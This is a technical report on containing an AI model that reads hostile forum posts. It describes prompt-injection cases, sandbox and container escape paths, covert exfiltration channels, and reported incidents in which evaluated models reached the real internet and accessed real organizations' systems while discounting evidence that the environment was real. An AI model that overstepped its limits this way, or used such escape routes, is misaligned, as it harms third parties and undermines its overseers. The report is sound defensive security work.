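# Running an AI observer on hostile input inside a locked-down container

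## What the observer does and what containment must prevent

An AI observer is a language model, together with the program around it, that reads material other people can write and reports on it. Companies and researchers use observers to watch forums, server logs and web pages that nobody has time to read in full. Some of that material is hostile input, written to turn the observer, or the software it depends on, against the person who runs it. Containment limits the damage when hostile input succeeds. On Linux, the observer is usually contained by running it in a container, which is a group of processes that run on an ordinary computer, the host, but have their own view of its files, processes and network.

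### One hostile post, two dangers

An observer might read each new post on a public forum for AI agents and file a short report giving the topic, whether the post looks like spam or an attack, and whether the operator should look at it. Such forums exist, including Moltbook, and so do programs that watch them. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which requests new posts every two minutes, 50 at a time, and never posts, comments or votes. In 78 days it stored 2,615,098 posts, a few of them 40,000 characters long. The project's software labels posts by matching keywords and patterns, while the observer in this example passes each post to a language model.

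The forum's server sends a hostile post as structured data, a parser unpacks the data, and an extractor pulls the readable text out of any web formatting. The program then pastes the text into a prompt, below the operator's instructions, and the model writes the report.

Text extraction can leave hidden instructions in the copy of a page that a model reads. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put six instructions for AI assistants into a fake council page about bin collections. Two never reached a model because extractors drop HTML comments and image descriptions, where those instructions were placed. The other four came through as ordinary text, though a person looking at the page would have seen only one of them. The page gave the price as £52 a year, but the model's copy also included, a few lines further down, a request to say that the service was free.

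A model that complies has fallen to prompt injection, which means it follows text in its input as if the operator had written it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older flaw, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because a language model has no such separation and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused one can do.

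Models have become much harder to confuse, though none is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was lower. In benchmark results given in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

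Even a 0.2% success rate would regularly let injections through on a busy forum. Gautam and colleagues used pattern matching to flag 9,247 posts as prompt injection, about 119 a day. If each had a 0.2% chance of success, one would succeed roughly every four days. This estimate is crude because the patterns catch posts that only quote an injection and miss ones that reword it, and the benchmark's attacks are probably better made than the forum's. But an attacker who fails can easily post again.

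A post can also cause harm before the model reads it. If the parser has a flaw, a post built to trigger it may make the parser run the attacker's code, and the model's resistance to persuasion does nothing to prevent this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates this kind of failure from prompt injection and describes a good public test of it. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, entrants had to break into AI coding tools through something the tool would ordinarily open, such as a web page, a code repository or a media file. The rules excluded tricks that only changed what the model wrote. Entrants still demonstrated flaws in all three targets: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

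Finding such flaws is also getting easier. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that researchers had published. Defenders benefit too. A Mozilla engineer told the outlet that each round of AI scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But few parsing libraries get as much attention as Firefox, so an operator who depends on several should plan for a flaw in one.

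The two dangers give an attacker different powers. An injected model can use only the tools that the surrounding program offers it. If its only tool is "file a report", the attacker can only make it file a false report. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Forcepoint consider a browser AI that can only summarize "low-risk" for this reason. But code that an attacker runs inside the parser can open any file, network connection or system service that the observer's process can open, whether or not the model was meant to use it. So an observer that only reads and summarizes still needs a container.

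### Three requirements

The observer must not be able to change its own code or the libraries it depends on. Otherwise one successful malicious post can keep affecting the observer after it has been read. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* shows how this could happen without any flaw in a parser. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on a personal computer, keeps a checklist file that the agent can edit and rereads at intervals, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. If the agent copies a malicious post into the checklist, it will reread that post as an instruction each time. The restriction must therefore also cover the prompt, the settings and anything else the observer reads at startup and follows.

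The observer must not be able to reach privileged services on the host, which are programs that run with administrator privileges and carry out requests from other processes. For example, a process that can send requests to the software that starts containers may be able to have it start a new container with no restrictions.

The observer must also be able to send data out only through a narrow channel, ideally one that accepts only reports in a fixed form. This is harder than it looks because fetching a web page also sends data out. When the observer requests a web address, whoever runs the server sees the whole address, including anything an attacker has added to it. One way to avoid this is to have a separate program outside the container fetch the posts and pass them in. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the connection to those servers needs the same scrutiny.

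Simon Willison, a software developer whom Irregular cites, calls a dangerous combination of three things the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An observer's job is to read untrusted content, so the operator can only reduce the other two.

### How a container works

Meeting the requirements depends mostly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and what every other program may do. A running program, called a process, has its own memory, but to open a file or send data over the network it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Linux has several hundred system calls, and for many of them the kernel checks which user the process belongs to. Root, the administrator account, passes nearly all of those checks.

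Software builds a Linux container from several Linux features, and namespaces provide much of the isolation. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one resource. A network namespace, for instance, can give the observer one tightly limited connection, or none. A mount attaches a set of files to a point in the directory tree, so a mount namespace lets the operator choose which directories the observer can see and which of those are read-only.

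The files usually come from a container image, a package that holds the program, its libraries and its default settings. A container engine, such as Docker or Podman, fetches the image and passes the operator's instructions to a smaller program called the container runtime, often runc. The runtime then has the kernel create the namespaces, attach the mounts, remove privileges and start the first process.

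The container shares the host's kernel, so the attacker's code makes its system calls to the same kernel that controls access to the host's files. A flaw in that kernel can undo all the other restrictions at once.

### Assume the attacker is already inside

Older network security checked users at the network's edge and trusted those it let in. Zero trust removes that automatic trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender views as compromised. A process's location gives it no access, and each of its requests must satisfy a policy.

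Rose and colleagues give the example of an airport, where security staff screen passengers once and everyone in the boarding area then counts as safe. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because a checkpoint cannot apply any policy to what happens past it.

It makes sense to trust nothing inside the forum observer's container. From here on, this report assumes that the attacker controls everything in it, including the program, the model's output and any stored files, passwords or other secrets. The attacker can skip any filter that the observer runs on its own reports, so the checks have to run outside the container. A correct password on a report proves which container sent it, but not who wrote the text.

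This caution is justified even though pattern matching flagged only 0.35% of the forum's posts, because the operator cannot tell beforehand which post will succeed as an attack, and may not be able to tell afterwards. Rose and colleagues note that an organization cannot impose its internal policies on general internet users, so the operator has to apply them to the observer instead. Fortunately, the observer needs very little to work.

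*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes among its design principles least privilege, which holds that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The forum observer's job is to take in a post, consult a model and hand over a report, so it doesn't need access to the operator's home directory or other programs' memory, or the power to install software. David C passes on a version for language models from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger on the forum may not read the operator's files, so the observer may not read them either while it processes the stranger's post.

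Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what they permit and refuse everything else. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may never show up in ordinary use. Fifty years later, Rashidi describes an automated study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

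### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the operator does all this and the attacker's code runs in a container with almost no privileges, the code may still be able to get information out. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers the same risk for a customer who gives private data to a borrowed program. The confinement problem is to run such a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds.

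The most obvious way for a program to leak data is through storage, by writing a file that an accomplice reads later. File locks can also act as storage. If a system refuses to open a file for reading while someone else is writing to it, an attempt to open the file reveals one bit, whether the file is busy or free. Lampson showed that two programs could pass a steady stream of bits with three such files, one for the data and two to signal "sent" and "received".

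Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce anyway. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, whose amount could encode a message. For the forum observer, the legitimate channel is the report. If the report form allows 16 topics, three labels (ordinary, spam or attack) and a yes-or-no flag for the operator's attention, there are 16 × 3 × 2 = 96 possible reports, and each can carry at most log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits. An attacker who can see the reports would need 39 of them to leak a 256-bit secret key. If the form were replaced with 500 characters of free text, drawn from 64 letters, digits and signs, one report could carry 3,000 bits, enough for eleven such keys.

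A covert channel carries information through an effect that nobody designed for that purpose. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in its own speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the effect is not zero.

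The remedies in the 1973 note carry over well to the observer. A confined program must have no memory from one call to the next, so the observer needs a fresh container for each post. Code that takes over during one post is then gone before the next arrives. Any untrusted program that the confined one calls must itself be confined. The caller should determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the supervisor (the kernel, in present terms) should enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Lampson conceded that enforcement could take substantial resources and offered a less demanding option of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate. The report form takes this approach by limiting what the observer can leak through its reports to 6.6 bits at a time, whether or not the observer is honest.

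Lampson thought there was no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An operator who cannot close them all can still make sure the container holds little worth leaking.

### A contained observer can still be wrong

Lampson began by setting aside a separate problem, that the borrowed program may do its job badly. There seemed to be no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program. Containment leaves the same problem unsolved. It can stop a deceived model from deleting files or sending passwords outside the container, but the narrow channel will still deliver a report that calls a scam harmless, because the report fits the required format.

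Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes such a case, in which attackers built an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling AI agents to treat it as the authoritative site. The security firm Zscaler tested 26 models on the fake site, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it as legitimate. No container setting would have changed their answer, but none of the 26 models was fooled when they had the genuine site for comparison.

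Lampson took some comfort in knowing that bad work leaves evidence, since the customer has the wrong output and can complain. The operator of a forum observer has less of this evidence, having set up the observer to avoid reading the posts. Checking a random sample of reports against the original posts restores some of it. Any program that acts on the reports should also treat them as hostile input, because a stranger may have chosen the contents of every field.

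## A published container configuration, setting by setting

A container can isolate a program well or hardly at all, depending on the options in the command that starts it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that build on the coding tool Claude Code, compares four ways to isolate an agent. It rates the isolation of ordinary containers as "setup dependent" and gives a hardened command for Docker. That command suits a coding agent, which has to read a project and write files. The forum observer needs less access, so its operator can restrict the container further.

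### The command, adapted for the forum observer

A small program on the host, called the launcher here, runs the following command once for each post.

```bash
docker run --rm -i --name "observer-$ID" \
  --pull never --log-driver none \
  --user 20001:20001 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --ipc none \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=16m \
  --network none \
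  --mount type=bind,src=/run/observer/model.sock,dst=/run/model.sock,readonly \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m \
  --cpus 1 --pids-limit 32 \
  observer:current
```

The launcher writes the post to standard input and reads at most 100 bytes of the report from standard output, two data streams that every Linux program normally starts with. The launcher accepts the result only if it exactly matches one of the 96 reports that the form allows, and counts anything else as a failed run.

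A process can also send data to its launcher through its error messages and its exit code, a number from 0 to 255. The exit code alone could carry 8 bits, more than the report's 6.6. The launcher therefore discards the error messages and checks only whether the exit code is zero.

The launcher generates the number in `$ID` itself. It should not reuse the post's identifier from the forum, because a command that the host runs should not contain text that an outsider controls. The `--rm` option deletes the container when the run ends. Without it, as Docker documents, anyone who controls the engine can restart a stopped container with all its changes intact. `--pull never` prevents Docker from downloading an image if the expected one is missing. `--log-driver none` prevents Docker from saving the container's output to a log, which by default can grow until it fills the host's disk.

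Forums complicate this arrangement because they send many posts in one response. Splitting the response into posts requires a parser, which belongs in its own container, started with the same options except `--mount`.

The archive that Gautam and colleagues described grew by about 33,500 posts a day, or one every 2.6 seconds. If an observer takes ten seconds to read a post and wait for the model, about four observers will be running at any moment. The limits in the command apply to each of them separately.

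### User and privileges

`--user 20001:20001` starts the program as an ordinary user instead of root. Anthropic's version uses the number 1000, which many Linux machines also assign to the first person given an account. Unless the operator has told Docker to map container users to different host users, the kernel treats user 1000 inside and outside the container as the same user, so code that escaped could open that person's files. Using 20001 avoids this as long as no account on the host has that number.

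`--cap-drop ALL` removes all capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides root's power. An ordinary user starts with no active capabilities but could otherwise gain some by running a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges. Both `--cap-drop ALL` and the `no-new-privileges` option prevent this, which serves the second requirement, keeping the observer away from privileged parts of the host.

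The guide also loads a custom seccomp filter, which restricts the system calls a process can make. The observer's command doesn't load one, so Docker applies its default filter, which blocks about 44 calls. A custom filter can block more, but it replaces the default instead of adding to it, so a carelessly written one may permit calls that the default would have blocked.

Either way, the observer can still make hundreds of different system calls to the shared kernel. An operator who cannot accept that risk can give the observer its own kernel, which usually makes it somewhat slower.

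### Files

With `--read-only`, the kernel blocks all changes to the files that came with the image, including the observer's program, libraries and prompt. This is the first requirement. It matters even when the launcher deletes the container after every post, because some parser flaws let an attacker write a file without being able to run code. On a writable disk, the attacker could use such a flaw to overwrite a library that the observer is about to load. The option does not protect the observer's memory, so code already running inside the process can change the observer's behavior until the run ends.

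Even with `--read-only`, directories mounted from the host stay writable unless the operator marks each one read-only. `/dev/shm`, a small in-memory directory that Docker provides for sharing data between processes, also stays writable. `--ipc none` removes it, which will break any program that relies on shared memory.

Most programs need to write temporary files, so `--tmpfs` gives the observer 16 MB of space in memory, which is erased when the container stops. `noexec` prevents the kernel from starting a program stored there, but an interpreter such as Python can still read and run a script from it, so an image with fewer tools is safer. Anthropic's command allows 100 MB of temporary space plus 500 MB for the agent's home directory.

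Anthropic's command also mounts a directory of source code from the host, read-only, for the agent to analyze. Anthropic warns that such directories often contain passwords and keys, for example in `.env` files, and an agent with read-only access can still leak them. The forum observer doesn't need a host directory, so none is mounted.

### Network and the way to the model

`--network none` leaves the container with only a loopback device, according to Docker's *None network driver*. Processes in the container can use it to reach only each other. This helps meet the second requirement, because the attacker's code cannot contact a privileged service that listens on the local network, and the third, because the code cannot contact a server on the internet.

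If the model runs on a provider's servers, the observer still needs one connection out of the container. The `--mount` line provides this through a Unix socket, which appears as a file and lets two processes on the same machine exchange data. A proxy on the host listens at the other end and checks each request. It adds the secret key that identifies the operator's account before forwarding the request to the provider, so the key never enters the container.

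An observer that the operator wrote can send its requests straight to the socket, but ready-made software often accepts only a web address. For Claude Code, the operator sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to a port on the container's loopback interface and runs a small relay that forwards the traffic to the socket. The proxy receives these requests unencrypted, so it can refuse any that do not look like a request to summarize one post.

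Marking the socket `readonly` stops the container from changing the file's permissions, but the container can still send and receive data through it. The mount's safety therefore depends on which program is listening. Mounting Docker's own socket there by mistake would defeat the second requirement.

The adapted command replaces the shorter `-v` in Anthropic's command with `--mount` so that Docker reports an error and does not start the container if the proxy is not running and its socket does not exist. With `-v`, Docker would create an empty directory in place of the socket and start the container anyway.

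An operator who runs the model locally can delete the `--mount` line. The report is then the only way for data to leave the container, but the model has to fit inside. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 4 GB for its weights alone, so the memory limit would have to rise at least tenfold. Reloading the model for every post would also be slow. Running it on a graphics card would mean giving the container access to the card, which exposes the card's driver, a large piece of kernel code, to the attacker. A model of that size is also probably easier to deceive than the best remote models.

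One compromise is to keep the local model loaded in a second container, also without a network, and mount that container's socket where the proxy's would be. The model then no longer starts fresh for each post, because the same process serves every observer.

For a public forum, the remote model seems the better choice. The container holds one public post and the operator's instructions, so the attacker's code would have little worth sending out. The case for a remote model is weaker if the observer reads private server logs. Anthropic notes that a sandbox does not change what the agent sends to the model, so the provider receives the logs even if nothing goes wrong.

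### Memory, processor and process limits

A hostile post can do damage without taking over the observer. For example, a few kilobytes of compressed data may unpack into gigabytes, and by default a container can use as much memory and processor time as the host has available. If the host runs out of memory, the kernel kills processes to free some, possibly including ones unrelated to the observer.

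`--memory 512m` limits the container's memory to 512 MB. If its processes exceed the limit, the kernel kills one of them and the run fails. Files in the temporary directory count toward the limit. `--memory-swap` also needs to be set because, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container without it may use as much swap space (disk space that stands in for memory) as it has memory, if the host has swap. Anthropic's command sets only `--memory 2g`, so on such a host the container can use up to 4 GB of memory and swap combined. Setting both options to the same value prevents the container from using swap.

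`--cpus 1` limits the container to the equivalent of one processor. The kernel slows a container that tries to use more but does not stop it, so a post that sends the parser into an endless loop would occupy that processor indefinitely. The launcher needs its own deadline, perhaps 60 seconds, after which it runs `docker kill`. An ordinary stop signal is not enough because the attacker's code can ignore it.

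`--pids-limit 32` stops a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine can't start any other process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, the kernel counts the tasks in the container's control group, and once the count reaches the limit, calls that create new tasks fail with an error. Threads count as tasks, so a limit that is too low will break even an uncompromised observer.

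### Testing each setting from inside

A container that starts without an error may still lack some of these protections. Anthropic gives a similar warning in the documentation for sandbox-runtime, its tool for isolating programs without a container: "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded." If the settings file is missing, the tool starts anyway, using strict built-in rules instead of the operator's.

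The launcher can check the settings by starting a container with the same options and running a test program in it instead of the observer. It should do this before any post arrives, since an attacker who controls a container can fake the results.

| Setting | Test inside the container | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `--user` | Print the user number | 20001 |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | List the capability sets in `/proc/self/status` | All zeros, including the line `CapBnd` |
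| `no-new-privileges` | Read `NoNewPrivs` in the same file | 1 |
| Default seccomp filter | Read `Seccomp` in the same file | 2, meaning that a filter is active |
| `--read-only` | Create a new file in the program's directory | "Read-only file system" |
| `--tmpfs` | Write a small program to `/tmp` and start it | The write succeeds, and starting it gives "Permission denied" |
| `--ipc none` | Look for `/dev/shm` in the list of mounts | Absent |
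| `--network none` | List network devices | Only `lo`, the loopback device |
| `--network none` | Resolve a name such as example.com | "Temporary failure in name resolution" |
| `--network none` | Connect to an outside numeric address | "Network is unreachable" |
| Proxy socket | Send a normal model request, then ask for another destination | An answer, then a refusal |
| `--memory`, `--memory-swap` | Read `memory.max` and `memory.swap.max` in `/sys/fs/cgroup` | 536870912 and 0 |
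| `--cpus` | Read `cpu.max` there | 100000 100000 |
| `--pids-limit` | Read `pids.max` there | 32 |

The last three rows are for hosts that use version 2 of control groups (cgroups), the kernel feature that enforces resource limits. Inside a container, common tools such as `free` report the host's figures, so they can't replace these files.

The exact error matters because one setting can hide the absence of another. If the operator forgets `--read-only`, the test program will probably still fail to write to the program's directory, since root owns it and the program runs as user 20001, but the error will be "Permission denied". Similarly, an ordinary user's active capabilities are all zero whether or not Docker dropped any. The difference shows only in `CapBnd`, which lists the capabilities a process could still acquire.

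The network needs more than one test for the same reason. A failed name lookup may only mean that the name server is down, while connections to numeric addresses still work. A timed-out connection is also ambiguous, since the machine at the other end may be switched off. The error "Network is unreachable" comes immediately from the container's own kernel and means that it has no route to try.

claude-sandbox's *Verification checks*, which belongs to a project for sandboxing Claude Code, offers a way to handle ambiguous results. It grades each attempt to get out as blocked, escaped or inconclusive. A single escape makes the whole test command fail, so an automated system can refuse to continue. claude-sandbox treats an inconclusive result as information only, which makes sense there because an AI model invents some of the attempts as it goes along. The forum observer's tests have known answers,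 so the launcher should refuse to start on any other result.

### Sandboxes that fail open

Claude Code has its own sandbox, which restricts the files and websites its shell commands can reach. On Linux, the sandbox depends on two additional packages. If one is missing, or the operating system is unsupported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Engineers call this failing open. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code fail closed, meaning that it exits instead.

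Claude may also get around the sandbox by retrying a command outside it when the restrictions cause the command to fail. A person or a second model usually has to approve the retry, but Anthropic lists exceptions. For example, if the user has already allowed a command such as `curl`, which fetches web pages, that permission also covers the unsandboxed retry. The operator can turn off these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

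These defaults are defensible for a programmer at a keyboard, who can read the warning and would be annoyed if the tool refused to start. But an observer runs unattended, so a warning gives no protection if nobody reads the log.

Docker can also fail open. In rootless mode, where an ordinary user runs the engine, it ignores the limits on memory, processor time and process count unless the host uses cgroup version 2 and the service manager systemd. Docker's *Tips* adds that even on a suitable host, ordinary users can typically limit only memory and process count, so the processor limit needs extra configuration. *Rootless Docker resource limit reset after each reboot and needs daemon reload*, a post on Docker's user forum, describes limits that stopped working when the machine restarted and returned only after the user reloaded two services. One complaint does not show that the problem is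 common, but it is a good reason to run the tests after every reboot as well as after every change to the command.

### A sealed environment that was open

Anthropic went without such a test for months. Before releasing a model, the company measures how well it can attack computer systems, partly with exercises built by Irregular, the security firm that wrote about OpenClaw's checklist file. According to the prompt for these exercises, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have access, and neither company knew.

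Anthropic found out in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that the configuration had left open (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

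In July, Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the program and environment around the model. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that.

By the end of August the explanation had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It also said that the models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

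In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had used AI agents to search for runs with internet access, and they had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

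The September assessment also withdrew part of July's account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements. It now describes their reasoning as biased and their actions as reckless. In one experiment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

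The revised explanation strengthens the case for containment, since it suggests that a model may disregard signs that it has crossed a boundary. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In August it advised evaluators to write limits into prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. That may help with a model that is trying to obey, but it won't stop an observer hijacked by prompt injection or an attacker's code running in a parser.

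The August guidance for outside evaluators is close to the forum observer's setup. By default the environment has no internet access, its only outside connection is to the model, the keys stay outside the environment, and someone verifies all this before every evaluation. An attempt to connect to an outside address takes seconds, while the seven runs behind the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

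It also matters where that attempt is made. Anthropic found that a model could reach the internet from inside a test environment or through the machines it was interacting with there, so a test in the model's own container might have missed some of the open paths. The forum observer can interact with only one program outside its container, the proxy, which has internet access by design. The table therefore includes a request that the proxy must refuse.

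## Dropping capabilities, and the container engine's socket

The observer's command removes every capability from the container, which limits what the observer's process can have the kernel do, but not what privileged services on the host can do. The container engine is the most dangerous of these services. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that agents in three popular AI coding tools could reach the engine from inside their sandboxes.

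### Root's power in 41 pieces

On older Unix systems, a web server that needed root only to open port 80 also had the power to erase the disk. Linux now divides root's power into capabilities, and the manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them. For example, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE lets a process use network ports below 1024, and CAP_SYS_TIME lets it set the clock.

Linux divides root's powers very unevenly among its capabilities. CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone allows a process to mount file systems, join other namespaces, operate many device drivers and suspend the seccomp filter of a process it is tracing. The manual says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Kernel developers are supposed to reuse existing capabilities for new features where they can, to keep the number manageable, and they have very often reused this one. Later versions of Linux added narrower capabilities for some of its functions,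 but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still covers those functions. The power to mount is especially dangerous in a container, because a process that can also reach the host's disk device can mount the disk and change any file on it.

### What a new program inherits

An attacker who takes over a process with no capabilities may try to gain some by starting another program. To work out what that program gets, the kernel keeps five sets of capabilities for each process (strictly, for each thread within it):

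- The effective set contains the capabilities that the kernel looks at when it checks permissions.
- The permitted set contains those that the process may switch on, by adding them to its effective set.
- The inheritable set contains those that the process can pass to a new program if the program's file has a matching mark.
- The ambient set contains those that pass to any ordinary program, with no mark on its file.
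- The bounding set limits what the process can gain from the file of a program that it starts.

A program's file can carry capabilities too, in a permitted set and an inheritable set of its own, along with a single "effective" bit. When a process starts a new program, the kernel calculates the new sets (marked with an apostrophe) from the old ones and the file's:

```
ambient'     = empty if the file is privileged, otherwise ambient
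permitted'   = (inheritable AND file inheritable)
               OR (file permitted AND bounding)
               OR ambient'
effective'   = permitted' if the file's effective bit is on,
               otherwise ambient'
inheritable' = inheritable
bounding'    = bounding
```

A privileged file is one that carries capabilities or changes the user or group of whoever runs it, as a setuid program does. Most setuid programs belong to root and carry no capabilities of their own. For these, the kernel acts as if the file's sets were full, and the calculation shrinks to this:

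```
permitted' = effective' = inheritable OR bounding
```

If the operator set `--user 20001` but forgot `--cap-drop ALL`, the observer would start with no active capabilities, but its bounding set would still contain the 14 that Docker grants by default. If the image included a setuid program such as `su`, that program would run with all 14, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could use them. The launcher's test therefore reads `CapBnd`, the bounding set. Red Hat notes that processes in a container can't regain capabilities the engine dropped before starting it, even through a setuid program.

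The following table shows how many capabilities a process would have under different options.

| Options | At the start | In the bounding set | After starting a setuid-root program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `--privileged`, as root | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| None, as root | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| `--user 20001` | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| `--user 20001`, `no-new-privileges` | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| `--user 20001`, `--cap-drop ALL` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

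The bounding set does not limit capabilities that a program gains through the inheritable set. Project Atomic (2016) examined a container whose inheritable set held the same 14 capabilities as its other sets, so a program file with matching inheritable capabilities could have restored them. Docker has left that set empty since a security fix in 2022.

### What Docker grants, and what "drop all" removes

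Six of Docker's 14 default capabilities concern files. CHOWN lets a process change a file's owner, FOWNER lets it act as the owner, and DAC_OVERRIDE lets it ignore the file's permissions. FSETID and SETFCAP concern the marks that give a program extra privileges, and MKNOD lets a process create device files. SETUID and SETGID let a process switch to another user or group, KILL lets it signal other users' processes, SETPCAP lets it adjust capability sets, and SYS_CHROOT lets it change which directory it treats as the top of the file system. The last three are NET_BIND_SERVICE; NET_RAW, which lets a process build its own network packets and so forge them; and AUDIT_WRITE, which lets it add records to the kernel's audit log.

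These defaults suit images that start as root, prepare some files and then switch to another user, none of which the forum observer does. Docker advises users to remove every capability that their processes don't explicitly need, and warns that the default set may give incomplete isolation, especially when combined with a kernel flaw. The defaults also depend on the software that starts the container. According to Red Hat, the specification for runc keeps only AUDIT_WRITE, KILL and NET_BIND_SERVICE. An explicit `--cap-drop ALL` makes it unnecessary to know which defaults apply.

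Dropping every capability can break programs in confusing ways. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* warns that some networking tools need NET_RAW. The kernel also refuses to start certain programs, with the error "Operation not permitted", if the bounding set excludes capabilities that their files carry. It does this because a program written to run with privileges may behave dangerously without them. For the observer, the right response is to remove that program from the image, since an observer with no network has little use for `ping`.

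Even with no capabilities, a process running as root is still user 0, so the kernel lets it change files that user 0 owns. Root owns most files in an image and most system files on the host. The observer therefore needs `--user` as well as `--cap-drop ALL`.

### no-new-privileges

`no-new-privileges` blocks the remaining way for a process to become user 0 again. It sets a permanent flag on the process, which every child process inherits. When a process with this flag starts a setuid program, the kernel ignores the setuid mark and runs the program as the current user. The kernel also grants no additional capabilities from the program's file.

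With only `--cap-drop ALL`, a setuid program would gain no capabilities but would still run as root and could change root's files. Adding `no-new-privileges` prevents this, but that flag doesn't remove existing capabilities, so a container that started as root would keep its 14 without `--cap-drop ALL`. Using both doesn't interfere with the observer, which never needs to become another user.

### How a seccomp filter decides

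A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call. The filter receives the call's number, its arguments and the processor type, and its return value determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process. A process cannot remove a filter once it is in place, and its child processes inherit it.

The filter receives arguments only as numbers. When a program opens a file, the argument is the address in memory where the file's name is stored, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. It can therefore refuse all attempts to open files but can't allow one file and refuse another. Mounts and file permissions have to control access to individual files.

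Docker's default filter returns an error for every system call that is not on its list. It allows some calls only with certain arguments. For instance, it allows `clone`, which starts new processes and threads, unless the arguments specify new namespaces. `socket` opens network connections, and the filter blocks a few kinds, including one that Docker started blocking in 2026 after a kernel flaw.

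Many of the system calls the filter blocks already require a capability that the observer lacks, such as those that mount file systems, load kernel modules, set the clock or restart the machine. Filtering them still helps because the kernel usually checks capabilities partway through a call. The filter stops the call before any of its code runs, so an attacker can't exploit a flaw in that code.

Other calls require no capability, which leaves the filter as the main protection. Docker blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers. It blocks the kernel's keyring, a store for passwords and keys, because containers share it with the host. It also blocks the creation of user namespaces. An ordinary user can hold every capability over the resources of a new user namespace, which gives an attacker access to kernel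 code that otherwise only root could run. According to the manual, creating one has required no capability since Linux 3.8, so `--cap-drop ALL` does not prevent it.

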